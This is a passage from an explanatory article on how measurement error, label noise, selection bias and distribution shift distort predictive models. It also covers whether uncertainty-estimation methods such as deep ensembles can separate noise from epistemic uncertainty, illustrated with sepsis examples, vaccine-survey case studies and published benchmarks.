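A million more patients with the same thermometer leave the noise at 1.0. More readings *per patient* do reduce it. With the average of two independent readings the noise is 0.83, and with four it is 0.70. (This fails if the errors repeat, as with a thermometer that always reads low for the same patient.)

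Feature error does more damage when it changes between training and use, so cleaning the training data can make predictions worse if nobody can clean the new data too. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) recommends that developers who want predictions train on data whose errors arise in much the same way as errors in the data the model will later receive. Suppose researchers train the model with an excellent thermometer, so that it learns to predict Z with a noise variance of 0.5, but ward staff then feed it readings from the cheap one. The prediction is now X, and the prediction error, e − u, has a variance of 1.5. A model trained on cheap readings would have achieved 1.0. If the researchers still use a noise variance of 0.5 to calculate their 95% intervals, those intervals contain only 74% of the outcomes.

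All of this assumes that the reading carries no information about the outcome beyond what Z carries. Nurses may measure more carefully when they already suspect sepsis, in which case the reading carries extra information and the formula no longer holds.

### Errors in the labels

Random errors in a numerical outcome don't bias the predicted average. If a laboratory's blood sugar measurements are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the model still learns the right average, with more noise around it. Errors in yes-or-no labels are different because their size and direction depend on the true label. A true 1 can only be wrongly recorded as 0, and a true 0 can only be wrongly recorded as 1.

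Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with the same readings have sepsis, and 10% of all labels flip at random. Five of the 50 true cases are then labeled as not having sepsis, and 95 of the other 950 patients are labeled as having it, so the data contain 50 − 5 + 95 = 140 recorded cases. A model trained on these labels learns to predict a 14% risk of sepsis for patients whose true risk is 5%.

In general, write Ỹ for the label in the file and Y for the true outcome:

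$$P(\tilde{Y}=1|x) = P(Y=1|x) + P(\tilde{Y}=1, Y=0|x) - P(\tilde{Y}=0, Y=1|x)$$

The model learns the true share of positives plus the false positives minus the false negatives. If p is the true share and every label has the same chance c of flipping, the error is c(1 − p) − cp, or c(1 − 2p). Although the flip rates are equal, the larger group produces more flipped labels. Gruber and colleagues conclude that equal flip rates cancel for every x only if the true share is 50% for every x. The features would then be useless for predicting the outcome.

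Errors from unequal flip rates can cancel, but only if the rates happen to balance at every level of risk. If doctors miss 10% of true cases, the false-positive rate needed to offset those misses is 0.53% for patients with a 5% risk and 4.3% for patients with a 30% risk.

With a 10% flip rate, a true share p becomes 0.1 + 0.8p, which preserves the order of the patients and leaves everyone on the correct side of 50%. A physician could safely use such a model to treat the patients at highest risk first, but one who treats everyone above 8% would treat the entire ward, since no prediction falls below 10%. If the flip rate differs between patients, for example because doctors find the disease harder to diagnose in the elderly, the ranking may be wrong too.

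The noise calculated from the file is also too high, at 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.12 instead of the true 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Gruber and colleagues call this bias a form of model uncertainty. This classification seems odd, because a network flexible enough to represent any relation would reproduce the false 14% exactly. But they are right that more cases won't reduce the bias.

Anyone who knows the flip rate can recover the true share: (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.05, or 5%. But the data don't include the flip rate. A recorded share of 14% fits perfect labels and a true share of 14%, a flip rate of 5% and a true share of 10%, or a flip rate of 14% and no sepsis. Test data with the same errors fit all of these equally well, so the model would look perfectly calibrated.

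In simple cases, a second label per patient can show how often labels are wrong. Two doctors who each flip 10% of labels independently will disagree about 18% of patients (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), whatever the true share, so the flip rate can be calculated from how often they disagree. This doesn't work if the doctors learned the same mistaken rule, because they will agree with each other and still be wrong. Researchers have run audits and labelling experiments to measure how often labels are wrong in real datasets.

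### Selection

Now suppose every record is accurate but some cases have none. Let R = 1 if the hospital recorded a case and R = 0 if not. A model trained on the records learns the distribution of Y among cases with R = 1. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(y|x,R=1) = \frac{P(R=1, y \mid x)}{P(R=1|x)} = \frac{P(R=1|y,x)}{P(R=1|x)} \; p(y|x)$$

The fraction on the right is the selection factor. Among patients with the same features, it is the share of cases with outcome y that the hospital records, divided by the share of all cases that it records. If the factor is 1 for every outcome, the missing cases only make the sample smaller.

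In another example, 200 of 1,000 similar patients have sepsis. The hospital records 90% of the septic patients and 30% of the others, perhaps because patients with mild cases go home before anyone opens a file. The data therefore contain 420 records, 180 from septic patients and 240 from the others. The selection factor for sepsis is 0.90/0.42 = 2.14, and the model learns a sepsis probability of 180/420, or 43%, instead of 20%.

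The same calculation is simpler in odds. The true odds of sepsis are 1 to 4 and septic patients are three times as likely to have a record, so the recorded odds are 3 to 4. If that ratio is three for every kind of patient, all the odds triple and the ranking doesn't change. If the ratio varies, the ranking can reverse. For example, a group with a true risk of 30% and complete records would look safer than the group with a true risk of 20%, whose recorded risk is 43%.

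Gruber and colleagues expect noise to be generally larger in the whole population than among the recorded cases, because the population mixes two groups with different averages. They leave out any difference in spread between the groups, but it can't be left out when outcomes are yes-or-no. In this example, the noise is 0.16 in the population and 0.24 among the recorded cases, because the share of sepsis among the recorded cases is closer to one half.

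How much can one conclude without any assumption about the missing 58%? The economist Charles Manski worked out the answer for problems of this kind. Let q be the unknown share of sepsis among the unrecorded patients. The true share is then

$$0.42 \times 0.43 + 0.58 \times q = 0.18 + 0.58\,q$$

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the true share lies between 18% and 76%. These limits, known as Manski's bounds, are 58 percentage points apart because 58% of the cases are missing. Collecting a hundred times as many records in the same way would not change them. Only knowledge from outside the file can narrow them. If the physicians are sure that septic patients are at least as likely as others to have a record, the recorded share can't be too low, and the upper limit falls from 76% to 43%. This assumption is modest and narrows the range considerably, but the new limit holds only if the assumption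 is true.

### Why "missing at random" is the wrong condition

Statisticians often justify an analysis of incomplete data by assuming that values are *missing at random*, meaning that the chance that a value is missing depends only on values that were recorded. Gruber and colleagues point out that when developers simply drop incomplete cases, this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. An unbiased model instead requires R to be independent of Y given x, which makes the selection factor equal to 1.

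A model can be biased even when values are missing at random. Suppose a hospital knows the outcome of every patient, and doctors ordered a lactate test for 90% of those who became septic and 30% of the others, regardless of the lactate level. The values are missing at random because whether a test result is missing depends only on the outcome, which is in the file. If the developers drop the patients without a test, the model again predicts a risk of 43% for patients whose true risk is 20%.

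The condition can also fail harmlessly. Suppose the laboratory's machine often breaks down on blood with little lactate, regardless of what happens to the patient later. Whether a value is missing then depends on the value itself, so the data are not missing at random. But the recorded patients at each lactate level are still typical of all patients at that level, so the model learns the right risks, though from fewer low-lactate cases.

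Assuming that values are missing at random helps with other tasks, such as estimating the average of a variable with gaps. In the lactate example, the assumption would even let the hospital correct the bias by weighting, because the hospital knows every patient's outcome. Filling in the missing lactate values is riskier, because an imputation that uses the outcome puts information about it into the features (target leakage), and the outcome isn't available for a new patient.

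### A quarter of a million answers a week

For a simple average, one can write down exactly how much harm selection does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a population of N people, of whom n appear in the data. The average of Y among recorded people differs from the average among all people by the covariance of R and Y divided by the recorded fraction f = n/N. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

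$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho_{R,Y} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

The correlation ρ between being in the data and having a high value of Y measures the quality of the data. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The square root reflects the quantity of data, and σ reflects the difficulty of the problem, since one respondent would be enough if everyone in the population had the same value of Y. The identity follows from algebra alone and holds for any sample, provided the recorded values are true.

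Even a very small ρ can greatly increase the error of an estimate from a large sample. In a simple random sample of the 230 million people who could vote in the United States in 2016, ρ would typically be about 0.00007 above or below zero. Using a large survey from before that year's presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate from the stated intentions of 2.3 million people would have the same mean squared error as one from a simple random sample of about 400. The usual confidence interval narrows around the wrong value as n grows, which Meng summarises as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a study of passively collected data from social systems, also reports that increasing the quantity of data alone brings little improvement.

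Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. They also need an outside benchmark, such as an election result or, for COVID-19 vaccination, the counts of administered doses that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official vaccination counts. The Delphi–Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses per wave and was 14 points too high. The Axios–Ipsos online panel, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was about 4 points off by then, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure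 in 10 of 11 waves. In April, a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey.

Under Meng's identity, even a small correlation between responding to a survey and being vaccinated can produce a large error. With 250,000 respondents out of 255 million adults, the identity's square-root term is about 32, so a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of about 16 percentage points when half the population has had the vaccine.

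Part of the explanation is that the Facebook survey's weights left out education and race, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. This can't be the full explanation, because the Household Pulse survey did weight on both. A small sample doesn't guarantee quality either. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two also missed the benchmark.

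In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped design and run the Facebook survey, objected to an earlier version of this analysis. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination but said its purpose was to follow trends and compare places. Ranking the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in the summer of 2021 would take a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people, not ten. They also pointed out that the identity has no term for false answers. If some people falsely report being vaccinated, ρ absorbs the error and no longer describes who responded.

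In the published paper, Bradley and colleagues accept the point about false answers, and their figures show the Facebook survey's rank correlation with the CDC's state figures rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May. But they also found that the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so its trends were biased too. Which part of a flawed dataset is usable seems to depend on the question, and identifying that part requires a benchmark.

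The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found that the Facebook survey in India, with about 25,000 responses a week, was off by 37 points on average, compared with 14 points for a telephone survey of about 2,700 people. Estimates of changes over time were more accurate than estimates of levels in both countries, as were estimates of the difference between women and men in the United States. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points.

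### From averages to predictions

Meng's identity and the vaccine surveys concern population averages, and Meng leaves predictions for individuals to a sequel. But the identity holds for any finite group, including all patients with the same readings. In the selection example, the correlation between having sepsis and having a record is 0.49, the square-root term is 1.18, and the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.4. Their product, 0.23, is the gap between the recorded sepsis rate of 43% and the true rate of 20%.

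Among cases with the same features, the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome can be zero even when the overall correlation is not, and only the former matters for a prediction. Suppose half of all adults have a degree, and 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates have had a vaccine. If graduates are twice as likely to answer a survey, and vaccination itself doesn't affect who answers, the raw average is 67% instead of 60%. A model that receives education as a feature still learns the correct rates of 80% and 40%. The bias affects the model only by leaving it fewer non-graduates to learn from.

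If vaccinated people are more likely to answer than unvaccinated people with the same education, both of the model's predictions are too high, and weighting by education can't correct them. The Household Pulse survey, which was 14 points off after weighting on education and race, looks more like this case. Errors in opposite directions in two groups can also leave the overall average correct while both predictions are wrong.

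### When a learned relation carries over

A model trained on accurate and complete records can still fail in another population. Let Z stand for everything relevant that nobody recorded. The relation that the model learns is an average over Z:

$$p(y|x) = \sum_z p(y|x,z)\; p(z|x)$$

Gruber and colleagues use this formula to state when the relation carries over. It does if both parts are the same in the new population, meaning that the outcome depends on x and z in the same way and that the unrecorded variables have the same distribution among cases with the same x. The features themselves may be distributed differently. A hospital with more elderly patients can use the model if age is a feature, provided the model has represented the relation well at high ages. (The straight line through a curve shows what happens if it has not.)

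If either part changes, the relation usually changes too. In the lactate example, the 30% risk was an average over equal numbers of high-lactate patients at 50% and low-lactate patients at 10%. In another hospital, 80% of the patients with the same readings may have high lactate because local family doctors refer only the sickest. The biology is the same, so a model with lactate as a feature would work there unchanged. A model without lactate would still predict 30%, but the true risk is now 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

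A missing feature can therefore do more than add noise. In a new population, it can also make the predicted averages wrong.

Unrecorded variables don't matter if they add no information about the label once x is known. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a photographer who trains a classifier on pictures of animals in European cities and zoos, then uses it on safari. The annotators see only the picture, so the label depends on the pixels and not on where the animal lives, and the relation between pixels and label should hold in Africa too. Gruber and colleagues add that this is true in theory, with unlimited data. In practice, giraffes are rare in the training set, so estimation uncertainty is high for them, and if the set contains no zebras, the model has no examples from which to learn the zebra label.

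Their other examples are less reassuring. A customer may give a product two stars for reasons the written review leaves out, and those reasons may differ between shops. Coding experts at different institutes follow different unwritten rules when assigning occupations to job descriptions, so a model trained on one institute's labels does not carry over to another.

Faulty records can look like a shift or hide one. Suppose the true risk of sepsis for patients with certain readings is 37.5% in two hospitals. One misses a fifth of its sepsis cases and records 30%, while the other misses a twentieth and records 36%. Someone who tests the first hospital's model in the second will conclude that the patients differ, when only the recording does. If both hospitals miss a fifth, the test will show no error, but the model will underestimate the risk in both. A model can also cause a shift if physicians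 treat the patients it flags early enough to prevent sepsis.

In principle, the remedy is to add every variable that affects the outcome, until the relation between features and outcome is the same everywhere. Gruber and colleagues admit that this has little practical value, because people rarely know all those variables, let alone how to measure them. But it explains why a medical expert who can name the most important ones may help more than another hundred thousand records. A change in the features is easy to see as new cases arrive, but a change in the relation between features and outcome cannot be seen until the outcomes are known, which is usually after the physician has had to act.

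### One recorded share, several truths

Suppose a file contains a million patients with the same readings, and 14% of them have a diagnosis of sepsis. Sampling error is negligible, since the 95% confidence interval extends only 0.07 percentage points either side. The true share may be 14%. It may also be 5%, either because one label in ten was flipped at random or because the labels are perfect but septic patients are 3.1 times as likely as others to appear in the file. All three cases would produce the same data, so adding another million patients from the same source would not help tell them apart.

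Some errors are visible in the data. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines 35 types for tabular data. A program can detect an empty cell or a salary of −65,000 without human judgement. The catalog separates such data errors from error indicators, such as outliers and bias, which only suggest that something is wrong and need a person to assess them. A body temperature recorded as 389 degrees is obviously wrong, but 39.8 recorded as 38.9 is hard to notice because 38.9 is a plausible temperature for a fever.

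A different kind of data helps, and a small amount is often enough. In the selection example, the hospital had no record of 58% of its patients, and the true share of sepsis could have been anywhere from 18% to 76%. Suppose its staff pick 100 of the unrecorded patients at random, trace all of them, and find that three had sepsis. A 95% confidence interval for the share among the unrecorded then runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, which puts the share among all patients between 18% and 23%.

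## Simulations and proofs: can software separate noise from ignorance?

In the invented examples so far, the true risk was known. A developer has only one dataset and doesn't know anyone's true risk, yet popular software gives two numbers with each prediction, one for noise and one for epistemic uncertainty. It calculates them with second-order methods, which compare several predictions for the same case.

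The best-known of these methods is the *deep ensemble*. Developers train the same kind of network several times on the same data, each time with different random starting weights and with the cases in a different order. Suppose three such networks predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital:

| | Predicted mean (days) | Stated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Network 2 | 6 | 5 |
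| Network 3 | 9 | 6 |

The software averages the three variances and reports the result, 5, as noise. It then compares the three means with their average of 6 days. The squared distances are 9, 0 and 9, which gives a variance of 6, and the software reports this as epistemic uncertainty. The total is 11. This is the law of total variance again, with the choice of network θ in place of the unrecorded feature:

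$$Var(\hat{y}|x) = \underbrace{E_\theta[Var(\hat{y}|x,\theta)]}_{\text{reported as noise}} + \underbrace{Var_\theta(E[\hat{y}|x,\theta])}_{\text{reported as epistemic}}$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually replace variance with entropy, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If three networks put the risk of sepsis at 10%, 30% and 50%, the entropies of their predictions are 0.47, 0.88 and 1.00, and the software reports the average, 0.78, as noise. The average prediction, 30%, has an entropy of 0.88, and the software reports the difference of 0.10 bits as epistemic uncertainty. This difference is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the choice of network. It measures how much uncertainty about the outcome would fall, on average, if we learned which network was right.

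Lisa Wimmer and colleagues criticised this measure in 2023. Total uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed one bit, so if every network predicts 50%, the measure counts the whole bit as noise and leaves zero for the epistemic part. Zero is right if the networks learned the 50% from a million patients, but wrong if they predict 50% because they have learned nothing.

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty should measure. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a learner that has ruled out every model except two, one that predicts yes with certainty and one that predicts no with certainty. Mutual information is then at its maximum of one bit, because the two predictions are opposite. Under the axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed, epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, because the learner has eliminated almost every possibility. A third group of researchers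 measures how far the case lies from the training data, which the example doesn't specify. Two programs can therefore both report "epistemic uncertainty" for the same patient but measure different quantities.

### Why a wrong mean looks like noise

Hospital files contain outcomes, not variances, so a network has to learn the variance indirectly. The usual penalty for a network that predicts a mean f̂(x) and a variance σ̂²(x) is

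$$\frac{(y-\hat{f}(x))^2}{2\hat{\sigma}^2(x)} + \frac{\log \hat{\sigma}^2(x)}{2}$$

A large stated variance makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. For a given f̂, the average penalty is lowest when the stated variance equals the average squared miss. By the bias-variance argument, that average contains more than the noise. If f(x) is the true mean and σ²(x) the true noise, the stated variance tends towards

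$$\hat{\sigma}^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + (f(x)-\hat{f}(x))^2$$

Suppose the true mean stay is 8 days with a noise variance of 5, but all the networks predict about 6 days. Each will estimate a variance of about 5 + 2² = 9. Because their predictions are nearly identical, the software reports a noise variance of 9 and almost no epistemic uncertainty. A physician would conclude that nothing can improve the prediction, although a better model would remove an error of two days.

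Jiménez and colleagues use this result to argue that second-order methods are "fundamentally incomplete". (The formula in the main text of their paper adds the noise to the average squared miss, which counts the noise twice and would give 14 here. The version in their appendix is correct.) The formula assumes that the network's misses on the training cases are typical. If the network memorises those cases, its misses on them will be too small and it will underestimate the noise.

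To show the effect, they simulated a curve with known noise:

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad Var(\varepsilon) = x^4$$

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve swings up and down more than seven times and there is almost no noise. Beyond that it is smooth, but the noise variance rises to 1 at x = 1. A deep ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the swings. In that region, its estimates were high for noise and low for epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was true.

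The test is hard because only about 18% of cases fall below 0.4 under the distribution used for x. A sample of 100 therefore has about 18 cases to show seven swings, too few for any general-purpose method to recover the curve. But a measure of ignorance should be high in that region. With 500 cases, the average error of the noise estimate fell from 0.24 to 0.12, though the estimate remained too high on the left.

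### What disagreement between networks measures

The other part of their argument concerns variance. In a simulation, researchers can draw as many samples as they like from the same population, so Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 and trained ten networks on each. For samples of 100 cases, the average variance of the predictions across these 200 networks was 0.041, while the deep ensemble's estimate was 0.007. For samples of 500 cases, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

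The ensemble's figure is too low because its networks all learn from the same sample. Their disagreement reflects the starting weights and the order of the cases, but not the variation from one sample to another. This omission matters more because people usually use the ensemble's average as the prediction. Averaging ten networks cuts the variance due to starting weights to a tenth but leaves the variance due to the sample unchanged, so the networks' disagreement measures variance that averaging has largely removed.

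Other second-order methods vary other things:

| Method | What differs between the predictions | What their spread misses, apart from bias |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and order of the cases | Variation between training samples |
| Bootstrap ensemble | The same, and each network trains on a random resample of the data | Whatever the original sample happens to lack |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The software switches off random units of one trained network | Differences between separate training runs |
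| Laplace approximation, variational inference | Weights drawn from an approximate distribution, often around a single solution | Other solutions that fit the data well |
| Evidential learning | Nothing; one network outputs the spread directly | Depends on settings of the training |

None of the methods includes the bias. In the samples of 100, the ensemble's average bias was 0.147. Its square, 0.022, is about three times the ensemble's estimate of epistemic variance.

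Jiménez and colleagues also write that every method they tested falls below the reference value, but their results contradict this. For samples of 100 cases, three Bayesian methods exceeded it, and the Laplace approximation reported 4.2, a hundred times the reference value. The researchers attribute such high values to a failure to learn the curve. Without a simulation, a user couldn't tell whether a method's figure was too high or too low, which casts doubt on their advice to treat it as a lower bound.

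In 2022, Viktor Bengs and colleagues proved that minimising a penalty on outcomes doesn't reward an evidential network for reporting its second-order uncertainty faithfully. For example, one network might put a patient's risk of sepsis at exactly 30%, while another puts it somewhere between 10% and 50%, with an average of 30%. Both give the patient the same probability of sepsis, so the patient's outcome can't show which spread was right.

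### One bit that no amount of data removes

Users may misinterpret mutual information even when it is calculated perfectly. In Young's example, all training cases have X = 0, and a hidden switch determines the outcome at X = 1. Before any data arrive, the two settings of the switch are equally likely, so uncertainty about the outcome at X = 1 is one bit. The outcomes at X = 0 are fair coin flips under either setting, so any series of n outcomes has probability (1/2)ⁿ under both. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the switch therefore remain even. At X = 1, the noise is zero and the mutual information stays at one bit, however large n is. A single observation at X = 1 would reduce the mutual information to zero.

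In Young's three-way division, the noise is therefore zero, and so is the *sample-reducible* uncertainty, which more of the same data would remove. The whole bit of uncertainty is *mechanism-reducible*, meaning that only data from another source would remove it. A hospital whose files contain no children has a similar problem when it makes predictions for a child, and adding the records of another hundred thousand adults may do little to help.

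If the switch determines the outcome only nine times in ten, one observation at X = 1 is no longer enough. The mutual information starts at 0.368 nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), and Young's bound implies that ten observations bring it below 0.01.

The counterexample refutes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, if "more data" means more of the same. Young acknowledges that it doesn't refute the weaker claim that *some* data would remove it, but replies that the literal version is the one used in practice. Many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases from the usual source, and researchers test new estimators by checking that the estimated uncertainty falls as the dataset grows. The theorem doesn't show how often such systems waste their effort, but it shows that a developer has to specify which data would reduce the uncertainty.

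Young also claims that a model predicting 50% at X = 1 would pass every calibration check. This is true only on average over many worlds with different switch settings. In the noise-free version, all outcomes at X = 1 within any one world are the same, so a handful of them would show that the model is miscalibrated.

Another of Young's examples shows that new data can increase the measured epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the outcome is a coin flip unrelated to the switch, and a sensor then reveals whether the two match. The outcome still has one bit of uncertainty. But anyone who learned the switch's setting could now work out the outcome, so the measure now counts that whole bit as epistemic uncertainty instead of noise.

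In one of two situations Young considers, an ensemble of eight networks trains on many simulated worlds, and the best prediction at X = 1 is 50%. As the networks trained for longer, they all approached this prediction, which removed the disagreement that was supposed to reveal ignorance. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

The other situation, a linear model with 60 weights and only 20 training cases, is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. The data leave 40 directions in the space of weights undetermined, and in those directions the weights stay where they started. The variance of the predictions is therefore proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights, so a developer who doubles that scale quadruples the reported epistemic uncertainty without learning anything new. Real ensembles lie between these two situations,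 so they needn't fail as badly as either.

### Do the two estimates move separately?

Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reported that estimates of noise (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) interact, and that ensembles separate them best. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found stronger evidence in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, where the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across methods from deep ensembles to evidential learning. At a correlation of 1, both estimates put the cases in the same order, so the second adds no information about which cases are more uncertain. The noise estimates also detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic estimates, and the two were equally good at predicting where human annotators disagreed.

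But a high correlation doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong. Patients with a rare disease may be scarce in the training data and also vary widely in how they respond to treatment. Both the true noise and the true epistemic uncertainty are then high for these patients, so accurate estimates of the two have to be correlated. For this reason, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) rejects correlation as a test and proposes two criteria instead. Each estimate should change with its own kind of uncertainty (consistency) and not with the other kind (orthogonality). Consistency alone isn't enough, because an estimate of *total* uncertainty changes with both.

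Since nobody can observe the true uncertainties in real data, de Jong and colleagues change one at a time. They vary the size of the training set, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty, and they shuffle a growing share of the labels, which should affect only noise. Then they correlate each estimate with the model's error rate. These are the results, in absolute values, for a deep ensemble that they trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the entropy measure:

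| What changes | Estimate | Ideal correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Epistemic | 1 | 0.97 |
| Size of the training set | Noise | 0 | 0.95 |
| Share of shuffled labels | Noise | 1 | 1.00 |
| Share of shuffled labels | Epistemic | 0 | 0.02 |

The epistemic estimate passes both tests, but the noise estimate fails one because it closely follows the error rate when only the amount of data changes. (One sentence in the revised 2026 version of the paper reverses the result for the noise estimate.) On four smaller datasets, no method consistently passed both tests.

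Whether it is reasonable to require orthogonality depends on how one measures uncertainty. In the earlier example of a straight line with a leverage of 1/5 and a noise variance of 4, the variance of the fit was 0.8. If the noise variance doubles to 8, the variance of the fit doubles to 1.6, so a correct variance-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty has to rise with the noise. Mutual information depends only on the ratio of the fit variance to the noise variance, so it stays at 0.13 bits. This may partly explain why the entropy measure did better in these experiments than a variance-based measure, whose epistemic estimate rose with the noise.

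Starting from a pretrained network seems to make separating noise from ignorance much harder. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on small photographs and measured an overall error score of 0.55, where 0 means perfect separation. The score for networks trained from scratch was 0.33. The pretrained copies also disagreed very little, which fits the account of Jiménez and colleagues, since most of their starting weights were the same.

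Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a larger difference with another kind of Bayesian network. They randomly replaced 10% to 50% of the labels and measured the percentage change in the epistemic estimate for each 1% change in the noise estimate. The ratio stayed below 0.05 when they trained the whole network with the Bayesian method, but was between 0.74 and 1.97 when they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian final part. Developers often prefer the second approach because it takes less computation.

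### A benchmark with known answers

These experiments change a whole dataset and look at averages, so an estimate could pass and still be wrong for individual cases. Checking single predictions requires knowing the true uncertainty at every x. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built a test where this is known. They kept the features of 13 real datasets and generated new outcomes by drawing the true relation at random from a known family of functions and adding known noise. They could then calculate how plausible each function was, given a training sample.

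Their measure of epistemic uncertainty under squared error has two parts. Suppose the plausible values for a patient's true mean stay have an average of 8 days and a variance of 2, and the model predicts 6 days. The epistemic uncertainty is then 2 + (8 − 6)² = 6, where the variance comes from the limited data and the squared difference from the model's own error. Jiménez and colleagues instead average over samples that the developer might have drawn. Wizgall and colleagues object that such an average doesn't describe what the developer's actual sample covers.

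They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks and compared each method's ranking of the cases by uncertainty with the true ranking. Rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The variational latent Gaussian process and a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process with a separate noise estimate did best on both. The second method limits how far each layer of the network can stretch or squeeze distances, so that a case unlike the training data still differs from them when it reaches the final layer. Evidential learning was among the worst.

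Every method's estimates tracked the first part of the epistemic uncertainty, the spread of plausible functions, more closely than the total epistemic uncertainty. This supports the claim that second-order methods miss the model's own error.

In the benchmark, the true noise and the true spread of plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so some correlation between estimates of the two is to be expected. An ordinary deep ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true value, while those of one method based on decision trees reached 1.00. By this standard, entanglement looks less serious than the 2024 results suggested. But low entanglement doesn't make an estimate accurate, and the two best methods' estimates were slightly more entangled than the true quantities.

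When the right answers are unknown, researchers often test whether epistemic uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar cases. Wizgall and colleagues also examined this kind of test, training the methods on white wines and checking whether their epistemic uncertainty could be used to identify red ones. When the red wines were far from the training data, the Gaussian-process methods were among the best and nearly perfect. When the researchers compared only wines at similar distances from the training data, ensembles did best, and the two best methods from the main benchmark did little better than chance. A method's rank therefore depends on which unfamiliar cases the tester picks.

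The benchmark covers only numerical outcomes. Methods also tended to do better when the true function came from a family like the one they assume. It is reassuring that the best and worst methods were the same for all three families the researchers tried, but real relationships may not resemble any of these families.

### Keep the pair, split it or replace it

Some researchers would keep both the noise estimate and the epistemic estimate but use them more carefully. Jiménez and colleagues ask developers to state which sources of variation their estimate includes and to check for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) give an applied case for keeping both in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*. As they extended their forecasts for the Mediterranean from one day to ten, the noise estimate rose and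 the epistemic estimate stayed stable. The two estimates were largely redundant for easy cases but complementary for hard ones. This is the behaviour one would hope for, but it can't confirm that the estimates are correct, because the true values are unknown.

Others would divide the uncertainty further, by source as Jiménez and colleagues do, or by remedy as Young does. Toure and Stephens divide mutual information by class, because a physician cares whether a model is unsure between two harmless conditions or between a harmless and a dangerous one. The share of class k is approximately the variance of its predicted probability divided by twice its average:

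$$C_k = \frac{Var(p_k)}{2\,\mu_k}$$

Dividing by μ_k keeps rare classes from having too little effect on the score. A class with an average probability of 1% can't have a variance above about 0.01, however much the networks disagree about it. In a test on photographs of the retina, the score determined which patients to refer to a specialist. Averaged over all referral rates, the share of serious cases that the model wrongly passed as safe was 35% lower than with ordinary mutual information. The score can improve the choice of whom to refer without perfectly separating noise from ignorance.

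Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the pair. In their decision-based account, reducible uncertainty is how much specified new data would, on average, lower a person's expected loss. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and how the data are collected. For the earlier coin with an unknown chance of heads, uncertainty about the next flip under squared error falls from 0.25 to an average of 0.22 after one flip, to 0.18 after ten, and towards 0.17 with unlimited flips. A thousand flips of an unrelated coin wouldn't lower it. Young's switch causes no paradox here, because the answer explicitly depends on where the data come from.

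Bickford Smith and colleagues treat mutual information as a rough estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, and interpret the entanglement in earlier studies as estimation error. They explain why mutual information can still help developers choose which cases to label next. In their simulations, it predicted what a model would learn about its weights from one more case better than it predicted how far the model's uncertainty would eventually fall.

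Their account gives the clearest guidance on which data to buy because it compares specific purchases. But in practice, the developer has to simulate the new data with the current model, and if that model is biased, the simulation will give a wrong estimate of what the model would learn from the real data. Replacing the vocabulary therefore doesn't remove the problem of bias.

### When the training records are wrong

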